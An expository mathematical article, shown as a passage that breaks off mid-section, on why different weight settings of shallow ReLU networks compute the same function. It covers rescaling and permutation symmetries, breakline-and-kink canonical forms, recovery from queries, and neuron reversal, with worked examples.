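# Parameter non-identifiability in shallow ReLU networks: when different weights compute the same function

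## Shallow ReLU networks and why people read their weights

A shallow ReLU network is a neural network with one hidden layer. It takes a list of numbers x and returns a single number,

f(x) = c + Σ v_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j),

where the sum runs over h hidden neurons. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Networks of this kind are about the simplest that can compute something other than a straight line or a flat plane, and many larger networks contain layers of the same form. Their weights have an awkward property. Two networks with quite different weights can give the same output for every possible input, and then nobody who sees only inputs and outputs can tell which network is at work. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

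The formula has few parts. Neuron j multiplies each input by an input weight (the list w_j), adds a hidden bias b_j, and passes the result through ReLU. An output weight v_j multiplies what comes out. The network then adds up the contributions of all the neurons, together with an output constant c. With one input and two neurons, a network might be

f(x) = 1 + 2·ReLU(3x − 6) − ReLU(x + 1).

At x = 4, the neuron with input weight 3 contributes 2 × 6 = 12, the other contributes −5, and the output is 1 + 12 − 5 = 8. At x = 0, 3x − 6 is negative, so the neuron with input weight 3 contributes 0. The other contributes −1, and the output is 1 − 1 = 0.

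Seven numbers specify this network. A *setting* is one complete choice of such numbers. For a network with d inputs and h neurons, a setting has h(d + 2) + 1 numbers. The function is the rule that assigns an output to each input, and one could record it as a graph without mentioning any weight. Training adjusts the setting, but a user of the trained network observes only the function. Two settings are *equivalent* if they give the same function on every input.

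A neuron with one input has a graph with one bend. For example, ReLU(x − 2) is flat at zero up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 1. An output weight of 6 makes the rising part steeper, and an output weight of −6 makes it fall. With two inputs, the graph is a sheet with one straight crease. The crease of 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10) lies over the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, which is the neuron's breakline. The sheet is flat at zero on one side of the crease and rises as a tilted plane on the other. On the rising side, the height is constant along any line parallel to the crease. It increases by 10 for each unit of distance in the direction (3, 4), which is perpendicular to the breakline, because (3, 4) has length 5 and the output weight is 2.

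### Two freedoms that every network has

Addition does not depend on order, so reordering the neurons leaves the network's output unchanged, and "neuron 1" is only a position in a list. The example above can also be written as 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(3x − 6). Each neuron must keep its output weight when it moves. Exchanging only the input weights and biases would give 1 + 2·ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(3x − 6), which equals 5 at x = 4 instead of 8.

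Positive rescaling is less obvious. For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z): if z is positive both sides equal λz, and if z is negative both are zero. One can therefore multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by λ, divide its output weight by λ, and leave the function untouched. So 2·ReLU(3x − 6) and 6·ReLU(x − 2) are the same function, and there is no end to the list:

| Input weight w | Hidden bias b | Output weight v | Where the graph bends (−b/w) | Slope after the bend (v·w) |
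|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | −24 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 60 | 2 | 6 |

The bend at 2 and the slope of 6 beyond it are properties of this function, but the weight 3 and the bias −6 are not.

The multiplier λ must be positive. With λ = −1 the rescaling fails, because when z is negative, ReLU(z) is zero but ReLU(−z) is positive. Networks built on tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, allow a change of sign instead of a change of scale, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list this sign flip in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

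A network with h distinct neurons has h! orderings, which is 2 for two neurons and 3,628,800 for ten. It also has h continuous scales, one positive number per neuron. The scales form a connected set, so the neuron in the table can move continuously through every setting (w, −2w, 6/w) with w > 0 without changing its output. The orderings are separate copies. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) records that rescaling and then reordering reaches the same settings as reordering and then rescaling.

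The scales also reduce the number of ways in which a function can vary. A network's functional dimension is roughly the largest number of independent directions in which small changes to the weights can change the function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that this dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two. A shallow network with two inputs and three neurons has 13 parameters, so its function can vary in 10 directions, with one direction lost to each neuron's scale. Orderings do not affect this count, because no small change to the weights turns one ordering into another.

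### Identifiable, up to what?

The word *identifiability* comes from statistics. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined it in 1949 to distinguish uncertainty caused by too few observations from uncertainty that would remain even with infinitely many. Under the usual definition, which concerns the second kind, a model's parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different probability distributions for the data.

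Suppose an instrument reports the product of two unknown numbers a and b, plus some noise. Enough readings will establish that the product is 6, but no number of them will distinguish a = 2, b = 3 from a = 1, b = 6. The product is therefore identifiable, although a and b are not. Basse and Bojinov's general definition lets us ask whether any quantity computed from the parameters is identifiable, which is the useful question for neural networks. The weights in the table above still carry information, because −b/w and v·w are fixed even though w alone is not.

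For a network, the function takes the place of the probability distribution. If the data consist of inputs and f(x) plus noise, the setting affects the data only through f, so equivalent settings predict the same data however much we collect. Under the strict definition, no shallow ReLU network has an identifiable setting, because we can always rescale a neuron without changing f. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about neural networks in general in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, where permuting the neurons is enough to make the setting non-unique.

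Every network fails the strict standard, so researchers use a weaker one. Grillo and Montúfar call reordering and positive rescaling the "trivial symmetries", and count a setting as identifiable if these two operations produce every setting equivalent to it. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses the same definition. Researchers set these two operations aside because they are possible for any weights, their effects are fully understood, and a convention can remove them. For instance, one can rescale each neuron until its list of input weights has length 1. The neuron 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10) then becomes 10·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 2), and its output weight is now the slope at which the function rises from the crease. One then sorts the neurons by a fixed rule. Researchers are interested in any difference that remains between two equivalent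 networks after these steps.

Reordering and rescaling neurons are usually the only ways to change a shallow ReLU network's weights without changing its function. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that the parameter settings for which this is true are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given setting. It also gives two three-neuron networks that compute the same function even though no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. Such exceptions matter more than their rarity suggests, for reasons involving small networks, redundant neurons and the course of training.

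### What people read off the weights

Equivalent settings of a network's weights give the same predictions, but which setting a network has matters to people who study how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs, and its mechanistic branch hopes to recover the algorithm that the network carries out. The weights are an obvious place to look, since they completely specify the network and researchers can inspect them without running it.

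Some current tests are built entirely around reading weights. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026), a language model receives the printed weights of a small ReLU network that predicts a material's heat capacity from 51 unnamed inputs. One input is a leak that the network should not rely on. From the printed numbers, the language model has to work out which input is the leak, and then change the weights until the leak has no effect on the prediction. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, with 2,753 weights and biases in total.

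People commonly interpret the weights in three ways. They take a neuron's input weights as the pattern it detects, so large positive weights on x₁ and x₂ suggest that it detects x₁ and x₂ together. They use the sign of its output weight v to judge whether the neuron raises the output (positive) or lowers it (negative). And they treat the size of a weight as a measure of its importance.

A clean example comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study by Elhage and others at Anthropic and Harvard of how networks represent more features than they have neurons. In one experiment, the network receives three inputs and has to return the absolute value of each. Each input is zero with some set probability and otherwise falls anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has six hidden neurons without biases and three outputs, each passed through a final ReLU. (The formula above has no final ReLU,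 but adding one changes nothing when the output is never negative.) After training, the network had two neurons for each input. For x₁, these are ReLU(x₁), which the paper calls the "positive side" neuron, and ReLU(−x₁), the "negative side" neuron, and they add up to |x₁|.

That description relies on all three habits. The input weights (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) give the patterns "x₁ is positive" and "x₁ is negative". Both output weights are positive, so both neurons increase the output, and the equal sizes suggest that they contribute equally. But the sizes are equal because Elhage and colleagues scaled each neuron, before drawing the weights, until its largest input weight had size 1. They point out that any hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. Training could just as well have produced 0.5·ReLU(2x₁) + 4·ReLU(−0.25x₁), which is also |x₁|. In that version, the positive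 side would seem eight times as important as the negative side if judged by input weights, and one-eighth as important if judged by output weights.

Researchers have interpreted more elaborate weight patterns in the same way. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed p. It interprets a neuron's input weights, plotted against the numbers they correspond to, as a square wave. A network built by hand from square waves was also more accurate than one built from smooth waves, which supports this interpretation beyond the appearance of the plot. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes each neuron by a single frequency, with one phase and magnitude for the input weights and another phase and magnitude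 for the output weights. It reports that the output phase is twice the input phase. In a ReLU network, positive rescaling would change both magnitudes but not the frequency or the phases.

The evidence that larger weights are more important is less consistent. *Circuit Insights* (2025), which studies features inside language models, observes that many of the strongest weight connections match meaningful steps of the computation. But it also reports a feature most strongly connected to the words "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead measures a weight's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the predictions change. In a ReLU network this is safer than using size, because zeroing a weight has the same effect on the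 function in every rescaled copy.

Some of these ways of reading weights survive reordering and rescaling, which preserve the direction of a neuron's input weights and the sign of its output weight. The ratios between a neuron's input weights also stay the same, so when Elhage and colleagues call the input with a relatively large weight a neuron's "primary" feature, rescaling can't change the ranking. But rescaling can change how the sizes of weights compare between neurons. In 0.1·ReLU(50x − 50) + 6·ReLU(x − 2), the first neuron has an input weight of 50 and adds a slope of 5, while the second has an input weight of only 1 and adds a slope of 6. Similarly, ranking the heat-capacity network's 51 inputs by the total size of their first-layer weights may give a different order after someone rescales a few neurons.

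Two networks that compute the same function can differ in the direction and sign of their weights as well as in size. In Ramakrishnan's pair of networks, every input weight that is positive in one is negative in the other. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, point out that interpretability techniques assume the weights or activities within a layer carry information about the whole computation, while many parameter settings, with different internal activity, support the same function. So anyone who interprets the pattern, sign or size of the weights has to ask whether the interpretation applies to the function or only to one of the many sets of weights that compute it.

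## Breaklines and kinks: a three-neuron network described by its function

Rescaling and reordering change a network's weights but leave the bends in its graph where they were. A list of those bends therefore describes every equivalent setting at once. A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is large enough to show how such a list works:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) − ReLU(−2x₁ + 2) + 3·ReLU(x₂).

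The output constant c is zero here. The three neurons have breaklines 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which divide the plane into seven regions. The function's graph is flat over each region and has a crease above each breakline.

Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*, replace a neuron's weights with four quantities. The *unit normal* n is an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to the breakline. Two such arrows exist, pointing in opposite directions, and this example uses the convention that the first non-zero entry of n is positive. The *offset* o locates the breakline along n, as the set of points x where n·x = o. The *kink* is |w| times v, where |w| is the length of the input weight vector. It equals the change in slope along a path that crosses the breakline at right angles. The *orientation* is positive if the neuron is active on the side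 n points to, and negative otherwise.

For 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5), the input weights (3, 4) have length 5. Dividing the breakline's equation by 5 gives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1, and the kink is 5 × 2 = 10. For −ReLU(−2x₁ + 2), the input weights (−2, 0) have length 2 and point left, so the positive normal is (1, 0) and the neuron has negative orientation. Its kink is 2 × (−1) = −2.

| Neuron | Unit normal | Offset | Kink | Orientation |
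|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 10 | positive |
| −ReLU(−2x₁ + 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | negative |
| 3·ReLU(x₂) | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | positive |

Positive rescaling affects none of these entries.

### Turning every neuron to the positive side

Only the neuron at x₁ = 1 faces the negative side. The identity ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z can turn it around. (At z = 3 both sides are 0, and at z = −3 both are 3.) Setting z = x₁ − 1 gives

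−2·ReLU(1 − x₁) = −2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 2x₁ − 2,

and the whole function becomes

f(x₁, x₂) = 10·ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3·ReLU(x₂) + 2x₁ − 2.

The three ReLU terms now contain all the bends, and 2x₁ − 2 is the affine remainder. Both formulas give −2 at (0, 0), where the original is 0 − 2 + 0 and the new one has ReLU terms of zero and a remainder of −2. Both give 2 at (2, 0), where the original is 2 − 0 + 0 and the new one is 2 − 2 + 0 + 4 − 2.

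The remainder is also visible on the sheet, in the region on the negative side of all three breaklines. Every ReLU term in the new formula is zero there, so f equals 2x₁ − 2.

The new formula is a standard description that anyone can compare with the standard description of another network. It is not another setting of the network's parameters, because a shallow ReLU network has no separate linear term like 2x₁. In some networks the leftover terms cancel, and then reversal does produce an equivalent setting.

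### Why the function fixes the description

A standard description is only useful if each function has just one. Dereich and Kassing prove this as a lemma. If a shallow ReLU network computes f, then either f is affine or

f(x) = Σ Δ_j ReLU(n_j·x − o_j) + a·x + b,

where the breaklines are all different, each n_j is a positive unit normal, and every kink Δ_j is non-zero. Apart from the order of the terms, f has only one expression of this form.

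To show that there is at least one, we start with any network that computes f. A neuron whose input weights are all zero contributes only a constant, which we add to b, and a neuron with v = 0 contributes nothing, so we can remove both. We then turn each remaining neuron to the positive side and collect the leftover affine terms. If several neurons share a breakline, we add their kinks and drop the breakline if the sum is zero.

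The proof that there is only one expression begins with the points where f has no gradient. Near a point on no breakline, every ReLU term is affine, so f is affine and has a gradient there. Near a point on exactly one breakline, all the other terms are affine, and adding them can't remove the bend, so f has no gradient at that point. Where several breaklines cross, f also has no gradient, because flat pieces that meet at a point give a gradient there only if they all lie in a single plane. The points without a gradient therefore make up exactly the union of the breaklines. A finite union of lines contains no other complete line, so f determines each breakline.

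The kinks can then be found from the gradient of f. When x crosses breakline j from its negative to its positive side, away from any other breakline, the gradient of term j changes from zero to Δ_j n_j, while the gradients of all the other terms stay constant. The gradient of f therefore jumps by Δ_j n_j. The breakline already determines n_j, so the jump determines the kink Δ_j. In the example, f has gradient (2, 0) at (0, −1) and gradient (0, 0) at (2, −1), with only the breakline x₁ = 1 in between. The jump is (−2, 0), which is −2 times the normal (1, 0), so the kink is −2.

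The only unknown left is the remainder, a·x + b, and one point off the breaklines is enough to find it. At (2, 1) the function equals 13 and has gradient (6, 11). The three positive-facing ReLU terms sum to 10 − 2 + 3 = 11 at this point, with gradient (6, 8) + (−2, 0) + (0, 3) = (4, 11). Subtracting the gradients gives a = (2, 0). Subtracting the values gives a·x + b = 2, and since a·x = 4, b = −2. Any other point off the breaklines would give the same a and b, which completes the proof.

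ReLU's lack of a derivative at zero is useful here, though it is often a technical nuisance in work on ReLU networks. Ramakrishnan also relies on it, and notes that earlier techniques for a complete classification required analytic activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

By the lemma, two networks compute the same function exactly when their breaklines, kinks and remainders agree. We can therefore check equivalence with finitely many comparisons instead of testing infinitely many inputs.

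The example's description has twelve numbers: an angle, an offset and a kink for each breakline, and three for the remainder. The function of such a three-neuron network can vary in only ten independent directions, because the two entries of a are not free parameters. The network has no separate linear term, so a must equal minus the sum of Δ_j n_j over the neurons that face the negative side. In the example that is −(−2)·(1, 0) = (2, 0).

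### A form without a convention

Breaklines and kinks do not depend on which side counts as positive. Crossing a breakline in the opposite direction swaps the slopes before and after and reverses their signs, so the change in slope is the same. The remainder does depend on this choice, which is arbitrary. Under the opposite convention it would be 6x₁ + 11x₂ − 10, the formula for f in the region on the other side of all three breaklines.

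Absolute values avoid the choice, because |−z| = |z|. For any number z, ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, which is z when z is positive and zero when z is negative. Substituting this into a network whose neurons all have non-zero input weights gives

f(x) = ½ Σ Δ_j |n_j·x − o_j| + ½ (Σ v_j w_j)·x + c + ½ Σ v_j b_j.

In the example, the sum of v_j w_j is 2·(3, 4) − (−2, 0) + 3·(0, 1) = (8, 11), and half of that is (4, 5.5). The sum of v_j b_j is −10 − 2 + 0 = −12, so the constant is −6:

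f(x₁, x₂) = 5|0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1| − |x₁ − 1| + 1.5|x₂| + 4x₁ + 5.5x₂ − 6.

This gives 5 − 1 − 6 = −2 at (0, 0) and 1 − 1 + 8 − 6 = 2 at (2, 0), as before. The affine part 4x₁ + 5.5x₂ − 6 is the average of the two remainders, 2x₁ − 2 and 6x₁ + 11x₂ − 10.

Schicho, Tewari and Warren (2025), in *Positivity sets of hinge functions*, use this form for shallow ReLU networks with an added linear term. They write each bend as plus or minus |L(x)|, where L is affine, and call its crease a valley if the sign is plus and a mountain if it is minus. Crossing to the side where L is positive adds 2L to the local formula for f at a valley and subtracts 2L at a mountain. Here the crease with kink 10 is a valley with L = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, so crossing to its positive side adds 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10.

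They also prove a lemma that explains where the linear part comes from. Suppose two points are symmetric about a centre p and close enough that every breakline near them passes through p. The gradients at the two points have the same sum for every such pair, because each neuron whose breakline passes through p is active at only one of the points. The same holds for points farther apart if they lie on opposite sides of every breakline. The points (0, −1) and (2, 1) meet this condition, and their gradients, (2, 0) and (6, 11), average to (4, 5.5).

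So f determines two combinations of weights, though it determines none of the individual weights in them. Whatever its number of neurons, every network that computes this f has Σ v_j w_j = (8, 11). If none of its neurons has all-zero input weights, it also has c + ½ Σ v_j b_j = −6. Ramakrishnan's two equivalent networks have input weights with opposite signs, but in both, the first combination is (0, 0) and the second is −8.

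### The same formula in circuit theory

Electrical engineers were using absolute-value formulas of this kind decades before ReLU became popular. In many circuit components, the graph of current against voltage is made of straight segments, and engineers usually described it by listing a linear formula for each region. Chua and Kang (1977), in *Section-wise piecewise-linear functions*, gave a single closed formula that holds for all inputs and takes little computer storage. Chua and Ying (1983), in *Canonical piecewise-linear analysis*, put whole circuits into the form a + Bx + Σ c_i|α_i·x − β_i| = 0 and showed that an equation of this form can approximate any continuous resistive nonlinear circuit as closely as desired.

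Tao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, trace shallow piecewise-linear networks back to this work and note that a shallow ReLU network can be converted into the canonical form. Their one-variable example equals x + 2 for x ≤ −1, −x for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and x − 2 for x ≥ 1, and its canonical form is x − |x + 1| + |x − 1|. The slope changes by −2 at −1 and by 2 at 1, and the coefficients of the absolute values, −1 and 1, are half of those changes. The linear part, x, is the average of the first and last formulas. For one input, *Stable Parametrization of Continuous and Piecewise-Linear Functions* (2022) likewise treats the sum of ReLUs and the sum of absolute values as variations of one representation.

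With one input, every continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces has exactly one canonical form. *Canonical piecewise-linear representation* (Chua and Deng, 1988) states this result and shows that it fails in higher dimensions, where a function has a canonical form only if it has the "consistent variation property". Roughly, each crease must run along a complete line or hyperplane, and the gradient must jump by the same amount all along it. This condition is necessary because every term |n·x − o| has such a crease. It is also sufficient, because subtracting half of each kink times the matching absolute value removes every crease, and a continuous piecewise-linear function without creases is affine.

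The function max(x₁, x₂, 0) fails the test. Its creases are three rays that start at the origin: the negative half of each axis, and the diagonal x₁ = x₂ where both inputs are positive. A neuron with a breakline along the diagonal would also bend the graph on the other side of the origin, where max(x₁, x₂, 0) is flat. Schicho and colleagues mention that computing this function takes two hidden layers. The corresponding step in the circuit literature was to nest absolute values. Kahlert and Chua (1990) proved in *A generalized canonical piecewise-linear representation* that one level of nesting is enough for every continuous piecewise-linear function of two variables.

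Shallow ReLU networks are thus a restricted class of piecewise-linear functions, and this restriction keeps their description short. If a crease could stop or change strength, describing it would require a separate entry for each of its segments.

### Output signs and several outputs

If a neuron is alone on its breakline, the function determines the sign of its output weight, which people read as "raises" or "lowers". The kink is |w|·v and |w| is positive, so the output weight v has the same sign as the kink. The kinks 10, −2 and 3 therefore fix the output signs as plus, minus and plus in every network that computes f with one neuron on each breakline. If two neurons share a breakline, f fixes only the sum of their kinks, so a kink of 3 could be the sum of 5 and −2, with one positive and one negative output weight.

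Even when the function fixes the sign, a positive kink means only that the sheet bends upward at the crease, as in a valley, and a negative kink only that it bends downward. The terms −2·ReLU(1 − x₁) and −2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) both have kink −2, but the first lowers the output to the left of x₁ = 1 and the second lowers it to the right. In the example, the neuron acts on the left, where its contribution is negative but increases with x₁, at a slope of 2.

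Many networks return several numbers, all computed from the same hidden neurons. Each neuron then has a list of output weights instead of one, and its kink becomes a vector. Suppose the example has a second output,

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5) + 3·ReLU(−2x₁ + 2).

The kinks of g are 5 × 1 = 5 at the sloping breakline and 2 × 3 = 6 at x₁ = 1. Since g does not use the neuron at x₂ = 0, its kink there is zero. In the same order, the kink vectors for the pair (f, g) are (10, 5), (−2, 6) and (3, 0). A breakline belongs to the pair if at least one entry of its vector is non-zero, so x₂ = 0 is a breakline of the pair even though it is not a breakline of g.

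Each entry of a kink vector gives the sign of the output weight for that output. If the neuron at x₁ = 1 is alone on its breakline, its output weight is negative for f and positive for g. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the ratio between its output weights, so the neuron with kink vector (10, 5) always affects f twice as strongly as g. Ramakrishnan also treats outputs separately, proving that two networks with several outputs are equivalent exactly when they are equivalent for each output.

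### Finding the creases from outputs alone

The lemma guarantees that the function determines the description. Someone who can choose inputs and see the outputs, but not the weights, can also find the description in practice. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) sets out the basic method, which is to follow the output along a straight line through the input space and look for points where its slope changes. A randomly chosen line crosses each neuron's breakline at a different point, provided no two neurons are multiples of each other.

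Along the points (t, t − 4), the example network outputs −2, 0, 0, 0, 14, 31 and 48 at t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The slope is 2 up to t = 1, then 0 up to t = 3, then 14 up to t = 4, and 17 after that. It changes three times, by −2, 14 and 3, so there are three breaklines.

The change of 14 differs from the kink because the walk crosses that breakline at an angle and takes steps longer than 1. The kink is the length of the jump in the gradient across the breakline, and small steps in each input give the gradient on each side. At t = 3.5, which is the point (3.5, −0.5), the output is 7. Increasing x₁ by 0.1 raises it to 7.6, and increasing x₂ by 0.1 instead raises it to 7.8, so the gradient is (6, 8). At t = 2, small steps leave the output at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0). The jump is therefore (6, 8), which gives a kink of 10 and a unit normal of (0.6, 0.8).

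The two straight pieces also determine exactly where the crossing is. A line with slope 14 that equals 7 at t = 3.5 equals 0 at t = 3, which is the point (3, −1). The offset is therefore 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.

At t = 1 the gradient changes from (2, 0) to (0, 0), a jump of −2 times the normal (1, 0). At t = 4 it changes from (6, 8) to (6, 11), a jump of 3 times (0, 1). The walk started on the negative side of all three breaklines, with output −2 at (0, −4) and gradient (2, 0), so the remainder is 2x₁ − 2. Once the observer knows roughly where the four straight stretches are, three outputs from each, twelve in total, are enough for the complete description.

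Finding the stretches can be much harder. Chen and colleagues give the example of a "bump", a one-input network that is zero except on a short interval. With the interval from 1 to 1.01, it is

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1.01) − ReLU(2x − 2.01).

The kinks at x = 1, 1.005 and 1.01 are 1, −2 and 1. They add up to zero, and the output rises only to 0.005 before it returns to zero. Earlier methods searched for a bend by comparing the slope at the middle of an interval with the slopes at its ends, then repeated the search in whichever half showed a difference. For the bump, all three slopes are usually zero, so the search detects no bend. An observer who doesn't know where the bump is has to try about as many points as there are bump-widths in the interval.

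Their algorithm returns a network whose average squared error is small for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It is not designed to recover every neuron and can replace a cluster of nearly identical neurons with a few representatives. The lemma assumes exact knowledge of f at every input, so it does not address what a limited set of outputs can establish.

Knowing a neuron's breakline and kink exactly does not determine which side of the line the neuron is active on. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), which recovers networks of various depths from their outputs, the equations of the breaklines determine the first layer's weights and biases only up to sign and scaling. The sign determines the active side, but −2x₁ + 2 = 0 and 2x₁ − 2 = 0 describe the same line. Measuring this neuron's kink does not help, because it is −2 whichever side the neuron is active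 on. Only the affine remainder can provide evidence about the side.

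## Small networks whose neurons can be reversed

The affine remainder often settles which side of its breakline a neuron is active on. In some networks it cannot, because two different choices of active sides leave the same linear part. The smallest example has one input and two neurons:

ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.

Both formulas give 2 at x = −2, 0 at x = 0.5 and 2 at x = 3. The graph falls with slope −1 until x = 0, stays at zero until x = 1, and then rises with slope 1.

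In the formula without a constant, the neuron that bends at 0 is active for negative x, and the neuron that bends at 1 is active for x above 1. In the formula with the constant −1, each neuron is active on the other side of its bend. Both neurons have undergone a *reversal*, which replaces (w, b) with (−w, −b) and keeps v. Positive rescaling cannot switch the side on which a neuron is active.

A two-neuron network that computes the valley needs one neuron at each bend, each with kink 1. That leaves four ways to choose the active sides:

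| Neuron at 0 active on the | Neuron at 1 active on the | Sum of the two neurons | Still to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) | 0 |
| right | left | ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) | −1 |
| right | right | ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) | −x |
| left | left | ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x) | x − 1 |

The output constant can supply 0 or −1, but a shallow ReLU network has no separate linear term to supply −x or x, so exactly two of the four patterns work.

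At x = 0.5, on the valley floor, both neurons are silent in the network with no output constant (the "silent version" below). In the other network (the "active version"), both neurons have the value 0.5, and the output constant cancels their sum.

The two neurons can also face the same way. The ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays there, equals ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1. Both neurons face right before the reversal and left after it, and their kinks change the slope by 1 and −1.

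### When a set of neurons can be reversed

All of this follows from the identity that turned neurons around earlier, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Take any set J of neurons and write z_j = w_j·x + b_j. Applying the identity to each neuron in J gives

Σ v_j ReLU(z_j) = Σ v_j ReLU(−z_j) + (Σ v_j w_j)·x + Σ v_j b_j,

with every sum running over J. If the vectors v_j w_j sum to zero, the linear term disappears, and the output constant absorbs what is left by changing from c to c + Σ v_j b_j. In the silent version of the valley, the products v_j w_j are −1 and 1, which cancel, and the products v_j b_j are 0 and −1, so the constant goes from 0 to −1.

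The condition is also necessary. As the absolute-value form showed, the function determines the sum of v_j w_j over the whole network. Reversing J changes the sign of J's part of that sum, so the total stays the same only if that part is zero. If every neuron has its own breakline and a non-zero kink, the canonical description implies that an equivalent network of the same size can differ only in the order, scale and active side of its neurons. A set of neurons in such a network can therefore be reversed together exactly when its vectors v_j w_j sum to zero.

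The vector v_j w_j is the gradient that neuron j contributes where it is active. A set of neurons is reversible when these vectors sum to zero. A single neuron with a non-zero kink can never meet this condition. Two neurons can meet it only if their vectors are exactly opposite, which makes their breaklines parallel. With d inputs and input weights in general position, any d of the vectors are linearly independent, so a reversible set needs at least d + 1 neurons. For example, a shallow network with 51 inputs and 32 neurons has no reversible set if its 32 input weight vectors are linearly independent. Reversal is therefore mainly a concern for networks with more neurons than inputs.

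The three-neuron network whose breaklines and kinks we worked out earlier has the arrows (6, 8), (2, 0) and (0, 3). None has a negative entry, so no selection of them adds up to zero, and the function determines which side of its breakline each neuron is active on.

The answer also depends on which networks we allow as alternatives. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* defines identifiability relative to a chosen family of parameter settings, and one of its examples is the family without an output constant. In that family, reversing neurons preserves the function only if the products v_j b_j cancel as well as the arrows. The silent version of the valley is identifiable in this family because the only other setting that computes the same function requires an output constant of −1.

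### Ten neurons and 252 arrangements

The number of equivalent arrangements can grow quickly. Consider a function with ten kinks of 1, at x = 1, 2, …, 10, and a linear term:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) + … + ReLU(x − 10) − 5x.

Reversing the neuron at k so that it faces left replaces ReLU(x − k) with ReLU(k − x) + x − k, which adds x to the linear term. Reversing five neurons therefore cancels the −5x. Any five of the ten can be reversed, so 252 of the 1,024 possible patterns of left- and right-facing neurons work. The output constant is minus the sum of the positions of the five reversed neurons.

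At x = 5.5, the number of active neurons in these networks ranges from zero to ten. If the neurons at 1 to 5 face left, none of the ten is active, and the output is just the constant, −15. If the neurons at 6 to 10 face left instead, all ten are active. Their values add up to 25 and the constant is −40, so the output is again −15.

The count depends on the kinks being equal. If the ten kinks had no special relation to one another, a network that computed the function with one pattern normally couldn't compute it with another.

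### Why tanh networks behave differently

In a tanh network, flipping the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weight together leaves the network's function unchanged, regardless of the other neurons' weights. A ten-neuron tanh network therefore has 1,024 sign patterns that all compute the same function.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no unnecessary neurons compute the same function only if reordering neurons and flipping signs turns one into the other. Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu summarise this result in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (2020). Their working hypothesis was that ReLU networks would behave in the same way, with positive rescaling in place of sign flips, but they had to adjust it to account for reversal.

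For ReLU, the same flip amounts to rescaling by −1, which changes the function. The original and flipped neurons differ by v|z|, so the flip turns an upward kink into a downward one. Adding a linear term or a constant cannot undo this, because v|z| itself has a kink.

The absolute-value form of ReLU makes the contrast clearer:

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

ReLU(z) can be written as ½z + ½|z|. Reversing a neuron changes the sign of z but keeps the output weight v. The term ½|z|, which produces the bend, stays the same. The term ½z changes sign, but because it is linear, the linear parts of other neurons can cancel the change. In a tanh neuron the whole function changes sign, so changing the sign of v is enough to compensate.

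Sussmann's theorem implies that a minimal tanh network is identifiable up to reordering and sign flips, but a minimal ReLU network may not be identifiable. Both versions of the valley are minimal, since a function with two bends needs two neurons, yet neither is identifiable.

### Two networks in the plane, and a lemma they contradict

With two inputs and no parallel breaklines, three neurons are the fewest that can be reversed. Petzka and colleagues give an example:

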